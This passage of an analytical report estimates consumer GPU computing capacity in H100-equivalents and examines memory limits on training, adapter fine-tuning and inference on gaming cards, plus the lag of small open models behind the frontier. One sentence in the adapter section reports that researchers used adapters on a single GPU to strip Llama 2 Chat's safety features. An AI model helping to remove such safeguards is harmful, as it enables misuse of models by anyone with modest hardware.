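The table gives dense speeds in trillions of operations per second. The H100e column divides each card's 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,980 trillion.

| Card | 8-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit with 32-bit accumulation | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTX 1660 (no tensor cores) | about 20 | about 10 | about 5 | 0.010 |
| RTX 3060 | 102 | 51 | 25 | 0.051 |
| RTX 4060 | 121 | 61 | 30 | 0.061 |
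| RTX 5070 | 247 | 123 | 62 | 0.125 |
| RTX 3090 | 285 | 142 | 71 | 0.144 |
| RTX 5080 | 450 | 225 | 113 | 0.227 |
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 330 | 165 | 0.334 |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 419 | 210 | 0.423 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 1,008 | 504 | 504 | 0.509 |

The RTX 3060 figures are based on HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 GA104 Specs*, and the RTX 4060 figures are based on Nvidia's 242 AI TOPS, which is also a sparse 8-bit figure. On paper, matching one H100 takes about 20 RTX 3060s but only three RTX 4090s.

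Epoch AI uses 8-bit formats in *AI Chip Sales* because, according to its documentation, AI companies now use them widely for inference and the major labs also use them for training. The documentation adds that the choice usually makes little difference to how chips compare. That holds for most data-center chips but not for GeForce cards, which, unlike the H100, don't accumulate in 32 bits at full speed. An RTX 5090 is worth 0.42 of an H100 at 8 bits but only 0.21 at 16 bits with 32-bit accumulation. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it is worth about 1.6 H100s, with 105 trillion operations per second against 67 trillion.

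### Cards without matrix units

Many older cards have no tensor cores. Nvidia introduced them with its Volta design in 2017 and brought them to gaming cards in 2018 with the RTX 20 series. The GTX 10 and GTX 16 series lack them, and AMD's gaming cards had no comparable units until late 2022.

These cards can still run neural networks on their ordinary cores, with each core doing one multiplication and addition at a time. Some can also pack several small numbers into the space of one large one. A GTX 1660 does about 5 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and about 10 trillion at 16 bits. At 8 bits it does about 20 trillion, using an instruction that multiplies four pairs of integers at once. A GTX 1060 also has the 8-bit instruction, but its 16-bit arithmetic is so slow that software converts 16-bit numbers to 32 bits first.

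For cards without matrix units, a generous count uses four times the 32-bit speed as the 8-bit peak. A stricter count uses only the 32-bit speed, since a lot of AI software doesn't support the packed instructions on old hardware. The choice changes a single card's figure fourfold but has little effect on the world total. If a quarter of all consumer GPUs lack matrix units and average 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second, they supply less than 4 percent of the world total. Using their 32-bit speed instead would lower that total by about 3 percent.

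### Which models supply the speed

TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the RTX 5070 was the most common GPU in November 2026, found in 3.68 percent of surveyed PCs, followed by the RTX 3060 at 3.57 percent. A year earlier, the RTX 3060 had been well ahead.

These percentages need a correction for PCs with only integrated graphics. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) gives Nvidia 72 percent of surveyed PCs, AMD 19 percent and Intel 8 percent. Nearly all of Nvidia's GPUs in PCs are discrete, and most of Intel's are integrated. If half of AMD's are discrete, about 82 percent of the PCs have a discrete GPU. The RTX 5070's share of discrete GPUs is then about 4.5 percent, or 14 million cards out of 310 million. That would be one in six boards shipped since the start of 2025, which is possible but probably too high, because Steam users have newer cards than other owners.

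Ranking cards by speed gives a very different order from ranking them by popularity. The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam. RTX 3060 потеряла лидерство* puts the old GTX 1650 at 2.41 percent on Steam and the high-end RTX 5080 at 1.84 percent. With the same correction, there would be roughly 9 million GTX 1650s and 6.5 million RTX 5080s. The GTX 1650s, which each do only about 12 trillion 8-bit operations per second, would supply a total of 50,000 H100e, while the RTX 5080s would supply 1.5 million. The RTX 5070s would supply another 1.7 million H100e, about 8 percent of the world total, and a nearly equal number of RTX 3060s would supply 0.7 million.

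DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026) lists the ten most common models, all from Nvidia. The RTX 5070 and RTX 3060 lead the list, followed by the laptop RTX 4060, the desktop RTX 4060, the RTX 3050, the RTX 5060, the RTX 5060 Ti, the laptop RTX 5060, the GTX 1650 and the RTX 4060 Ti. Assuming the models without a published share have shares in line with their rank, the ten make up a little over a third of discrete GPUs. Their weighted average is about 130 trillion operations per second, a little faster than a desktop RTX 4060.

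Laptop GPUs are slower than their names suggest. The laptop RTX 5090 has fewer than half as many cores as the desktop card. HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* gives it 1.4 to 1.8 quadrillion sparse 4-bit operations per second (42 to 54 percent of the desktop figure), depending on how much power the laptop supplies. Desktop cards that share a name can also differ in speed. The 6-gigabyte RTX 3050 in HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture GPUs List* does 54 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, while the original 8-gigabyte version does about 73 trillion.

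The survey has other weaknesses as a measure of the mix. Jon Peddie Research's *Surprise Steam says more gamers use Nvidia than AMD* warns that the data make it hard to separate desktop boards from integrated and mobile graphics. The sample also shifts from month to month. TechPowerUp notes that the number of users with Simplified Chinese as their language jumped when the RTX 5070 previously ranked first, in February and September.

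### The world total

The Steam survey lists too few models to add up the world's cards model by model, so the central estimate sorts them into five groups. Each group's speed is based on the cards in it. The group sizes are judgments based on the survey and adjusted for the older cards in the rest of the installed base.

| Group | Share of cards | Cards (millions) | Average 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | Total 8-bit speed (10^21 per second) | H100e (millions) |
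| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No matrix units: GTX cards, older AMD cards | 25% | 77.5 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Entry level: RTX 2060, 3050, 3060, most gaming laptops | 30% | 93 | 100 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Middle: RTX 3070, 4060, 4060 Ti, 5060, 5060 Ti | 25% | 77.5 | 150 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Upper: RTX 3080, 3090, 4070, 5070, 5070 Ti | 15% | 46.5 | 250 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Top: RTX 4080, 4090, 5080, 5090, best workstation cards | 5% | 15.5 | 500 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
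| All | 100% | 310 | 135 | 41.9 | 21 |

The fastest 20 percent of cards supply 46 percent of the total FLOP/s, and the top group supplies almost a fifth. Errors in the number of old cards barely change the total, but raising the top group's share of cards from 5 to 7 percent, and lowering the share without matrix units by the same two points, would increase it by 7 percent.

The low case assumes the smallest plausible installed base and an older mix of cards, with 40 percent lacking matrix units and 2 percent in the top group. The high case assumes the largest plausible installed base and a newer mix, with 15 percent lacking matrix units and 8 percent in the top group.

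| Case | Cards (millions) | Average 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | Total 8-bit speed (per second) | H100e (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 210 | 100 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 11 |
| Central | 310 | 135 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 21 |
| High | 375 | 170 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 32 |

The number of cards and their average speed affect the estimate about equally. Varying only the number shifts the central estimate within a range of 14 to 26 million H100e, and varying only the speed shifts it within a range of 16 to 27 million.

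The low and high cases are both somewhat extreme, because the number of cards and their average speed tend to move in opposite directions. If people keep cards for a shorter time, fewer are in use, but the missing ones are mostly old and slow. A mean life of four years instead of six cuts the number of desktop boards by 29 percent, but it cuts total board speed by only 23 percent if boards sold since 2022 are on average twice as fast as earlier ones.

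The choice of arithmetic changes the result more than either assumption does. At 16 bits with 32-bit accumulation, nearly all GeForce cards count for half as much relative to an H100, and the central estimate drops from 21 million to about 11 or 12 million. The lower figure is better for most training, while the higher one is reasonable for inference in 8-bit integers. Both figures assume peak speeds and don't account for memory, links between cards or idle time.

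### AI Impacts' estimate from spending

In April 2023, AI Impacts estimated computing capacity from spending, so it did not need to know how many cards existed or which models people owned. Its total for all GPUs and TPUs was 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21.

The spending figures came from consulting firms' reports on the GPU market for 2017 to 2022. AI Impacts filled in earlier years by assuming slow growth before 2017 and fast growth afterwards. For speed per dollar, it used trend lines that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted in 2022 to a large set of GPUs. The central estimate used the trend for all GPUs, the low estimate used the one for GPUs popular in machine learning, and the high estimate used the one for the best-value cards. AI Impacts removed GPUs that had probably failed by assuming that lifespans were normally distributed with a standard deviation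 of 1.5 years.

AI Impacts estimated Google's TPUs separately, using the published speed of one data center in Oklahoma, at about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. It justified adding this to the 32-bit GPU total by saying that the two formats cover the same range of values, but a format's range has nothing to do with how fast a chip can process it. TPUs were less than 1 percent of the total, so the error has little effect on it.

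The 32-bit basis is a bigger problem, because it ignores matrix units. An RTX 3060 does 12.7 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and eight times as many 8-bit operations on its matrix units (tensor cores). An H100's 8-bit speed is about 30 times its 32-bit speed. Dividing the GPU total by the H100's 32-bit speed would give 59 million H100s. If every GPU had a gaming card's matrix units, the total 8-bit speed would equal only 16 million H100s. Even that is too high for early 2023, when many cards had no matrix units.

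Comparing the two methods requires using 32-bit speeds for the card count as well. The central estimate for September 2026 is then about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, only a third more than AI Impacts' figure from three and a half years earlier. Consumer cards became much faster in that time, so AI Impacts' figure is probably too high for consumer cards alone. With 310 million cards in use, its GPU total would require an average of 12.7 trillion operations per second, the speed of an RTX 3060. The typical card in early 2023 was slower, probably around 7 trillion. At that speed, the same number of cards would provide about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is within AI Impacts' range but only a little over half its central estimate.

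Integrated graphics, apparently including the GPUs in Apple's devices, probably account for part of the gap. A billion integrated GPUs at 1 trillion operations per second each would add 1 × 10^21. Data-center GPUs add little in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip before the H100, does 19.5 trillion, so even 5 million of them would add only 0.1 × 10^21. But they cost several times as much per unit of speed as gaming cards, so converting spending into computing power with a single trend for all GPUs probably overstates how much computing power data centers bought.

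AI Impacts checked its result against PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022 with 2.56 × 10^24 operations over 64 days. If the result is right, training PaLM took about 0.01 percent of the world's capacity, which AI Impacts considered plausible. The check is weak, because 0.001 percent or 0.1 percent would have seemed plausible too. In December 2024 AI Impacts added a note that its figures probably reflect maximum rather than typical performance. Every total in H100e has the same limitation.

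### Thirty gigawatts of Fortnite players

In 2026 Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, measured gaming hardware by its electricity use. He said players of the company's game Fortnite have about 30 gigawatts of computing power in their PCs and consoles. He was responding to a deal between AMD and Meta for up to 6 gigawatts of AI hardware, according to Zuhair in *Fortnite Gamers’ PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers*.

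The number of machines implied by the claim is possible. Traders Union's *Tim Sweeney calculates Fortnite community has 30 gigawatts of computing power* reports that Sweeney assumed 350 watts to 1 kilowatt per device. Thirty gigawatts would power 86 million machines at 350 watts each, or 30 million at 1 kilowatt. Zuhair puts Fortnite's monthly players at 110 to 120 million, so between a quarter and three quarters of them would need a machine that draws that much power. Three quarters is hard to believe, because many people play on phones or handheld consoles that draw only a few watts, and a PlayStation 5 typically draws about 200 watts during a game.

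Zuhair writes that the figure "does add up," but warns that it covers the whole player base, not the number playing at any moment. It also includes consoles, which the count of 310 million consumer GPUs leaves out. If those GPUs average about 160 watts at full load, running all of them at once would take about 50 gigawatts, so 30 gigawatts for the players of one game looks high.

A gigawatt of gaming hardware also provides much less AI compute than a gigawatt of data center. Perhaps half of a gaming PC's power goes to the GPU, which leaves 15 of the 30 gigawatts. An RTX 3060 does 0.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second per watt and an RTX 5070 does about 1 trillion, so 15 gigawatts of these cards provide 5 to 8 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center also draws about twice as much power as its AI chips. But an H100 does 2.8 trillion operations per second per watt,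 so a 30-gigawatt data center could run about 21 million of them, and newer AI chips are more efficient.

The headline of Zuhair's article goes further and ranks the players' PCs above the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined, but the article gives no calculation. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which GeForce cards perform at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed. An RTX 3060 performs 0.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second. If every PC had one, 30 to 86 million PCs would reach 6 to 17 × 10^18 operations per second, compared with about 14 × 10^18 for the 500 supercomputers in June 2025. Each card would be about 500 times as fast in the 8-bit arithmetic that matters for AI.

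## Memory limits on training, fine-tuning and inference

A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can run or lightly fine-tune language models of about 30 billion parameters (weights). With standard methods and without using the PC's main memory, it can train models from scratch only up to roughly a billion parameters.

Memory limits AI work through its capacity and its bandwidth. Capacity, the number of bytes the memory holds, determines whether a model fits. Bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from that memory per second, determines how long the chip waits for data. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) lists 24 GB and about 1 terabyte (TB) per second for an RTX 4090, and 80 GB and 3.3 TB per second for an H100. Training on a gaming card usually runs out of capacity first, while answering one person's questions depends mostly on bandwidth.

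### Sixteen bytes per parameter

In each training step, the software runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error, and works backwards to find how the error changes with each weight. These rates of change are called gradients. An optimizer, usually Adam, then adjusts the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight.

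Most large models train in mixed precision, which means that the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but the software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Small adjustments to the weights would otherwise be lost to rounding. *ZeRO* (2019) adds up the memory, and the last column applies its count to a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | Model with 7 billion parameters |
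| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Researchers still use this count, for instance in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). Some leave out the master copy, which lowers the total to 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB for this model.

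No single gaming or workstation card holds 112 GB:

| Memory | Example | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter | Cards needed to hold 112 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GB | RTX 4060 | 0.5 billion | 14 |
| 12 GB | RTX 3060, RTX 5070 | 0.75 billion | 10 |
| 24 GB | RTX 4090 | 1.5 billion | 5 |
| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | 2 billion | 4 |
| 96 GB | RTX PRO 6000 | 6 billion | 2 |

An H100 can't hold it either. Data centers get around this by splitting the model across chips with fast links.

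The real limits are lower than the table suggests, because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Activations take more memory when the chip processes more text at once. *ZeRO* gives the example of GPT-2. Its 1.5 billion parameters need 24 GB at 16 bytes each, but standard software could not train it on a 32 GB GPU. Developers can save memory by discarding most activations and recalculating them later. According to *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026), this cuts activation memory by over 80 percent but requires 30 percent more arithmetic.

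*Quartet II* (2026) gives an idea of the practical limit for training with standard methods on an RTX 5090. In its tests, the largest model that fit in the card's 32 GB had 1.1 billion parameters, even with the master copy of the weights in 16 bits. The model trained quickly, at 28,000 tokens (word fragments) per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 52,000 with much of the work in 4 bits.

### Fine-tuning with adapters

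Fine-tuning every weight takes as much memory per parameter as training from scratch. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If X is a layer's input and W its frozen weight matrix, the layer's output becomes:

XW + s × X × L1 × L2

The thin matrices L1 and L2 form the adapter, and s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If L1 has 8 columns and L2 has 8 rows, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many. Only the adapter needs gradients and optimizer averages, so the frozen weights now take up most of the memory.

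*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the frozen weights too, by storing them in 4 bits. It spaces the 16 possible values to match the bell curve that trained weights usually follow, and gives each block of 64 weights its own scaling constant. The chip converts weights back to 16 bits each time it uses them, so the method saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights took about 5 GB and the adapter 26 MB. A 33-billion-parameter model fit on a 24 GB card and took less than 12 hours to fine-tune. A 65-billion-parameter model needed just under 48 GB, compared with more than 780 GB for ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning.

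*FinLoRA* (2024) shows how much the format of the frozen weights affects memory use. Fine-tuning an adapter for Llama 3 8B took about 31 GB with 16-bit weights, 11 GB with 8-bit weights and 8.3 GB with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit version would be slightly too large for an 8 GB card but would fit comfortably on a 12 GB one. Llama 3 70B needed 43 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for any current gaming card but not for a 96 GB workstation card.

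It is less clear how much adapters reduce quality. Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA matched full 16-bit fine-tuning, provided every layer had adapters. But their direct comparisons with full fine-tuning covered models of up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those for which the method is attractive. Yang and Wen cite later work in which adapters fell short on many tasks. Still, adapters are clearly good enough for some changes that worry regulators. Researchers used them to remove the safety features of Llama 2 Chat with only one GPU.

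### Compressing the gradients

*GaLore* (2024) describes a different way to save memory, which also works for training from scratch. The method keeps all the weights trainable but projects each layer's gradient matrix onto a much smaller one before passing it to Adam. Adam keeps its averages only for the small matrix, and the software then expands the resulting update to full size.

The loss of quality was tiny in the main test. After 19.7 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 14.65, compared with 14.61 for Adam with 8-bit averages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. However, this was a single trial run on 64 A100 data-center GPUs.

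*Q-GaLore* (2024) made the method fit on a gaming card by also storing the weights in 8 bits. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 GB of memory, compared with 26 GB for 8-bit Adam, and ran on a single RTX 4060 Ti with 16 GB. After 5.2 billion tokens, however, perplexity was 18.83, about 4 percent worse than with 8-bit Adam.

### Borrowing the PC's main memory

The most effective way to work around a card's limited memory is to keep most of the data in the computer's main memory and send it to the card one layer at a time. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) popularized this method, and the software has improved a lot since then.

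Offloading depends on the connection between main memory and the card, which on many PCs carries only 16 to 32 GB per second, a small fraction of the card's own memory bandwidth. Offloading still works because moving a layer takes the same time however much text the card processes with it, so with enough text in each batch, the next layer arrives while the card is still calculating the current one. Yang and Wen timed this on an RTX 4090 with a 14-billion-parameter model. With 32 text sequences per batch, the backward pass through a layer took 340 milliseconds, while moving its gradients out and updating its weights on the CPU took 220, so the card hardly had to wait. With 16 sequences, the backward pass took only 170 milliseconds, and the card was idle part of the time.

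Single gaming cards can now train models at respectable speeds. The table combines results from Schultheis and Alistarh with results from *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows the time needed to process a billion tokens at each speed.

| Card | Model size | Main arithmetic | Tokens per second | Time for 1 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 7 billion | 8-bit | 1,400 | 8 days |
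| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 7 billion | 16-bit | 768 | 15 days |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | 14 billion | 16-bit | 341 | 34 days |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 7 billion | 8-bit | 4,300 | 3 days |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 14 billion | 8-bit | 2,000 | 6 days |

These speeds are more than fast enough for fine-tuning. An RTX 4090 would fine-tune the smaller model on 10 million tokens in about 40 minutes, and an RTX 5060 Ti in two hours. In a test of the same 8-bit software, Schultheis and Alistarh fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school math problems and raised its accuracy from 6 to about 37 percent, slightly higher than with 16-bit training.

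Training from scratch takes far longer. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs at least 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for 7 billion parameters. Training on that much text would take the RTX 4090 about a year and the RTX 5060 Ti more than three. GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 training operations would take the RTX 4090 about 3,400 years, so training a frontier model on one card would be impractical even if the card had enough memory.

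Utilization figures for such runs depend on the peak rate assumed for the card. Schultheis and Alistarh report 61 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model on the RTX 4090, which is correct only if the peak is the halved rate for 32-bit accumulation. The run reached 28 percent of the 661 trillion operations per second used to rate the card at 0.334 H100e. This is another reason to start training estimates from the lower total of 11 or 12 million H100e.

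Few gaming PCs have enough main memory for this, since most have 16 or 32 GB. Schultheis and Alistarh needed about 54 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model, even after reducing the optimizer's data to 16-bit precision. Yuan and colleagues report 57 GB, although their own count of 12 bytes per parameter would require at least 84 GB. Adding memory is usually easy, but the memory shortage of 2026 made it expensive.

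Claims about much larger models depend on unusual machines. Yang and Wen advertise fine-tuning of models with more than 123 billion parameters on an RTX 4090. On a PC with 256 GB of main memory, their method handled models of up to 24 billion parameters without losing speed, and up to 90 billion by also using solid-state drives. Using the drives for everything possible reduced speed by 30 to 50 percent. Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200, a data-center GPU, in a server with 1.5 TB of main memory.

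### Small models and modified cards

Models that already fit in a consumer card's memory get no benefit from a data-center card's extra memory. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image generator trained from scratch on one RTX 4090 in 149 hours for about $49, using at most 15.25 GB of memory. The RTX 4090 ran the same work almost twice as fast as Nvidia's A40, an older data-center card with 48 GB.

Owners can also modify a card to increase what it can do. *Unlocking Turing Tensor Cores* (2026) reports training a small language model on an RTX 2080 Ti with 22 GB of memory. Nvidia sold the card with 11 GB, and workshops double the memory by soldering on larger chips. The researchers also bypassed a limit they attribute to Nvidia's driver, raising measured 16-bit matrix speed from 41.5 to 74.7 trillion operations per second. Training sped up less because it also depends on memory bandwidth and other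 steps.

### What fits when a model is only answering

Inference needs no gradients or optimizer averages. The weights take 2 bytes per parameter at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits, or about 0.54 bytes once scaling constants are included. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model therefore take 14 GB, 7 GB or just under 4 GB. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually reduces quality very little. At 4 bits the loss is larger but often acceptable, and below 4 bits it grows quickly.

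A model also needs working memory for the conversation. For each token, it stores two sets of numbers per layer, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. A typical recent model of around 30 billion parameters might have 64 layers, each storing keys and values for 8 attention heads of 128 numbers. At 8 bits that makes:

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 = 131,072 bytes per token

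A context of 8,192 tokens, about a dozen pages of text, then takes 1.1 GB of memory. A context of 262,144 tokens, which some models now accept, takes 34 GB, more than an RTX 5090 has.

If a quarter of the card's memory goes to this cache and other overhead, the largest models that fit are:

| Memory | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GB | 3 billion | 6 billion | 11 billion |
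| 12 GB | 4.5 billion | 9 billion | 17 billion |
| 24 GB | 9 billion | 18 billion | 33 billion |
| 32 GB | 12 billion | 24 billion | 44 billion |
| 96 GB | 36 billion | 72 billion | 133 billion |

Epoch AI estimates lower limits, about 27 billion parameters for an RTX 4090 and 40 billion for an RTX 5090. It allows about 7 GB for the cache at 8,000 tokens, probably because it assumes an older design with separate keys and values for every attention head. At 20,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models can reach in a single answer, this cache would grow to 16 GB and leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on an RTX 4090.

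The share of the consumer stock with enough memory depends on the model's size. Most cards with matrix units have at least 8 GB, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Cards without matrix units supply only 4 percent of the stock's raw speed, so excluding them changes the total little. A 30-billion-parameter model needs about 24 GB. Cards with that much memory probably supply less than a fifth of the raw speed, since even the fastest group includes many RTX 4080s and 5080s with only 16 GB.

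### How fast one user gets an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight that the model uses. This sets an upper bound on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits take up 14.6 GB. An RTX 4090 can read them about 69 times a second and an H100 about 226 times, so those are the maximum tokens per second for one user, not counting reads of the cache. The H100 is 3.3 times as fast but, at the prices Schultheis and Alistarh give, costs about 15 times as much.

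Peak arithmetic speed hardly matters here. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so 69 tokens per second need fewer than 4 trillion operations per second, around 1 percent of what the RTX 4090 can do. Bandwidth is a better basis for comparing chips on this workload. The RTX 4090 has 0.30 times the bandwidth of an H100, close to its arithmetic rating of 0.33 H100e. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists the RTX 5090's bandwidth as 1.8 TB per second, which is 0.55 times that of an H100, compared with 0.42 by arithmetic. The cheaper RTX 5060 Ti has 0.14 times the bandwidth of an H100 and 0.10 times the arithmetic speed. The total of 21 million H100e therefore, if anything, understates what gaming cards could do for single users, as long as the model fits in memory.

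### Why serving many users favors data-center chips

A company with many users handles their requests in batches, so the chip reads each weight once for the whole batch instead of once for each user. Total output rises almost in proportion to the number of users until the chip reaches the limit of its arithmetic speed or memory.

Gaming cards run out of memory sooner when serving several users at once, because each user needs a separate cache. With the same 27-billion-parameter model, 1.1 GB of cache per user and 2 GB of overhead, an RTX 4090 has room for 6 users and an H100 for 59. Each pass reads the weights once and all the caches, which limits total output to about 290 tokens per second on the RTX 4090 and about 2,500 on the H100. The H100's maximum speed is therefore 3.3 times the RTX 4090's with one user and nearly 9 times with a full batch on each card.

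The RTX 4090 produces more tokens per dollar of purchase price than the H100, but the H100 produces more than five times as many per watt, which matters a lot to a company that runs its chips all day. This comparison uses a model small enough to fit in the gaming card's memory. The largest open models need hundreds of gigabytes even at 4 bits, so a provider has to spread them over many chips.

### Models that run on one card in 2026

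Many developers publish their models' weights, and several release sizes that suit a single gaming card. In May, Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, listed the best choices for an RTX 4090. The memory and maximum-speed columns come from the arithmetic above.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Weights at 4 bits | Maximum speed (tokens per second) | Reported speed (tokens per second) |
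| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 14.6 GB | 69 | 30–40 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | 31 billion | 16.7 GB | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | 3 billion | 18.9 GB | 617 | 100–120 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (Google) | 26 billion | 3.8 billion | 14.0 GB | 487 | 40–50 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 11.3 GB | 514 | 45 |

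The last three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many blocks of weights for each token. All the weights still have to fit in memory, but the chip reads far fewer of them per token, so these models can answer faster.

The reported speeds are rough. The two models that use all their weights for every token reach about half of their maximum speed, which is plausible. The mixture-of-experts models fall much further below their maximum, and memory doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20b should be less than half as fast as the larger Qwen model. Differences in software are a more likely reason. The blog dropped DeepSeek V4-Flash from its list because the model needs at least 33 GB of memory, slightly more than an RTX 5090 has.

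### How far they trail the frontier

The main study of this gap is Epoch AI's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, which Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson published in August 2025. They took the best open models with up to 28 billion parameters for the years when the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and up to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 was out. They fitted one trend line to these models' best scores and another to the best scores of any model, then measured the average time between the lines.

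| Measure | Average lag |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge questions | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, votes by users comparing answers | 12.4 months |

In July 2025, for example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. By then frontier models had improved further, and GPT-5 scored 69 in August.

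Owners of cheaper cards were closer behind than one would expect from their hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 42 on the same index, one point below o1-mini from September 2024. The model fits on a 12 GB card at 4 bits, with plenty of room for the cache.

The true lag is probably longer than the test scores imply. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the lag is longest in user votes, which are harder to prepare for. Small models can also store fewer facts. The study's limits assume short contexts, and the newest frontier models have improved most on long tasks. However, user ratings were rising faster for consumer-size models than for frontier models, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

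These data end in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work through late October 2026, includes no newer study of consumer cards, but it does include newer estimates for open models of any size. Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the frontier by about three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. In October 2026 it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If models that fit on one card trail the best open models by another three to nine months, as the 2025 figures suggest, adding this to the four-month average gives a total lag of about 7 to 13 months in 2026, though this is a guess that combines studies with different measures.

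The conference talk *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast a longer wait, with a model running on a single RTX 5090 matching GLM 5.2, a large open model, in about 18 months. GLM 5.2 was probably already a few months behind the best closed models, which implies a total lag of well over 18 months.

### Desktops with one large shared memory

Some recent desktop computers let the GPU use the same large memory as the CPU. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB of this unified memory, four times the memory of an RTX 5090. It can hold the full 112 GB needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model, or a model with well over 100 billion parameters for inference at 4 bits.

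The machine's memory is slow, however, at about 300 GB per second, compared with 448 GB per second for a mid-range RTX 5060 Ti. At that speed, a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could produce at most 8 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models suit the machine much better. One with 120 billion parameters that uses 5 billion per token would take about 65 GB and could in theory reach 110 tokens per second.

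Schultheis and Alistarh measured a training speed of 2,400 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on a machine with large but slow memory. The RTX 5060 Ti reached 1,400 and the RTX 4090 reached 4,300, even though both fetched most of their data from main memory. A GPU with small, fast memory and good offloading software can therefore train faster than a machine with large, slow memory. Apple's largest desktops are faster for inference. Apple has sold the Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of unified memory and a bandwidth of about 800 GB per second.

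Desktop computers whose GPUs share the system's memory, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, fall outside the definition of consumer GPUs used here, but they are not data-center accelerators either. Including them would barely change the total in H100e. Nvidia's advertised speed for the DGX Spark corresponds to about 250 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.13 H100e, so a million of them would add only 130,000 H100e to the total of 21 million. They matter more for a rule meant to limit who can run large models, because a single desktop can hold models that would otherwise need several gaming cards.

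## Training on many gaming cards in one building

Servers full of gaming cards can train language models of a few billion parameters about as efficiently as data-center chips. In recent tests, groups of 4 to 96 cards used roughly 50 to 75 percent of their peak speed for training. Frontier models are much harder to train on gaming cards, because developers have to split them across so many cards that the slow links between the cards delay the calculation.

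### What the cards send each other

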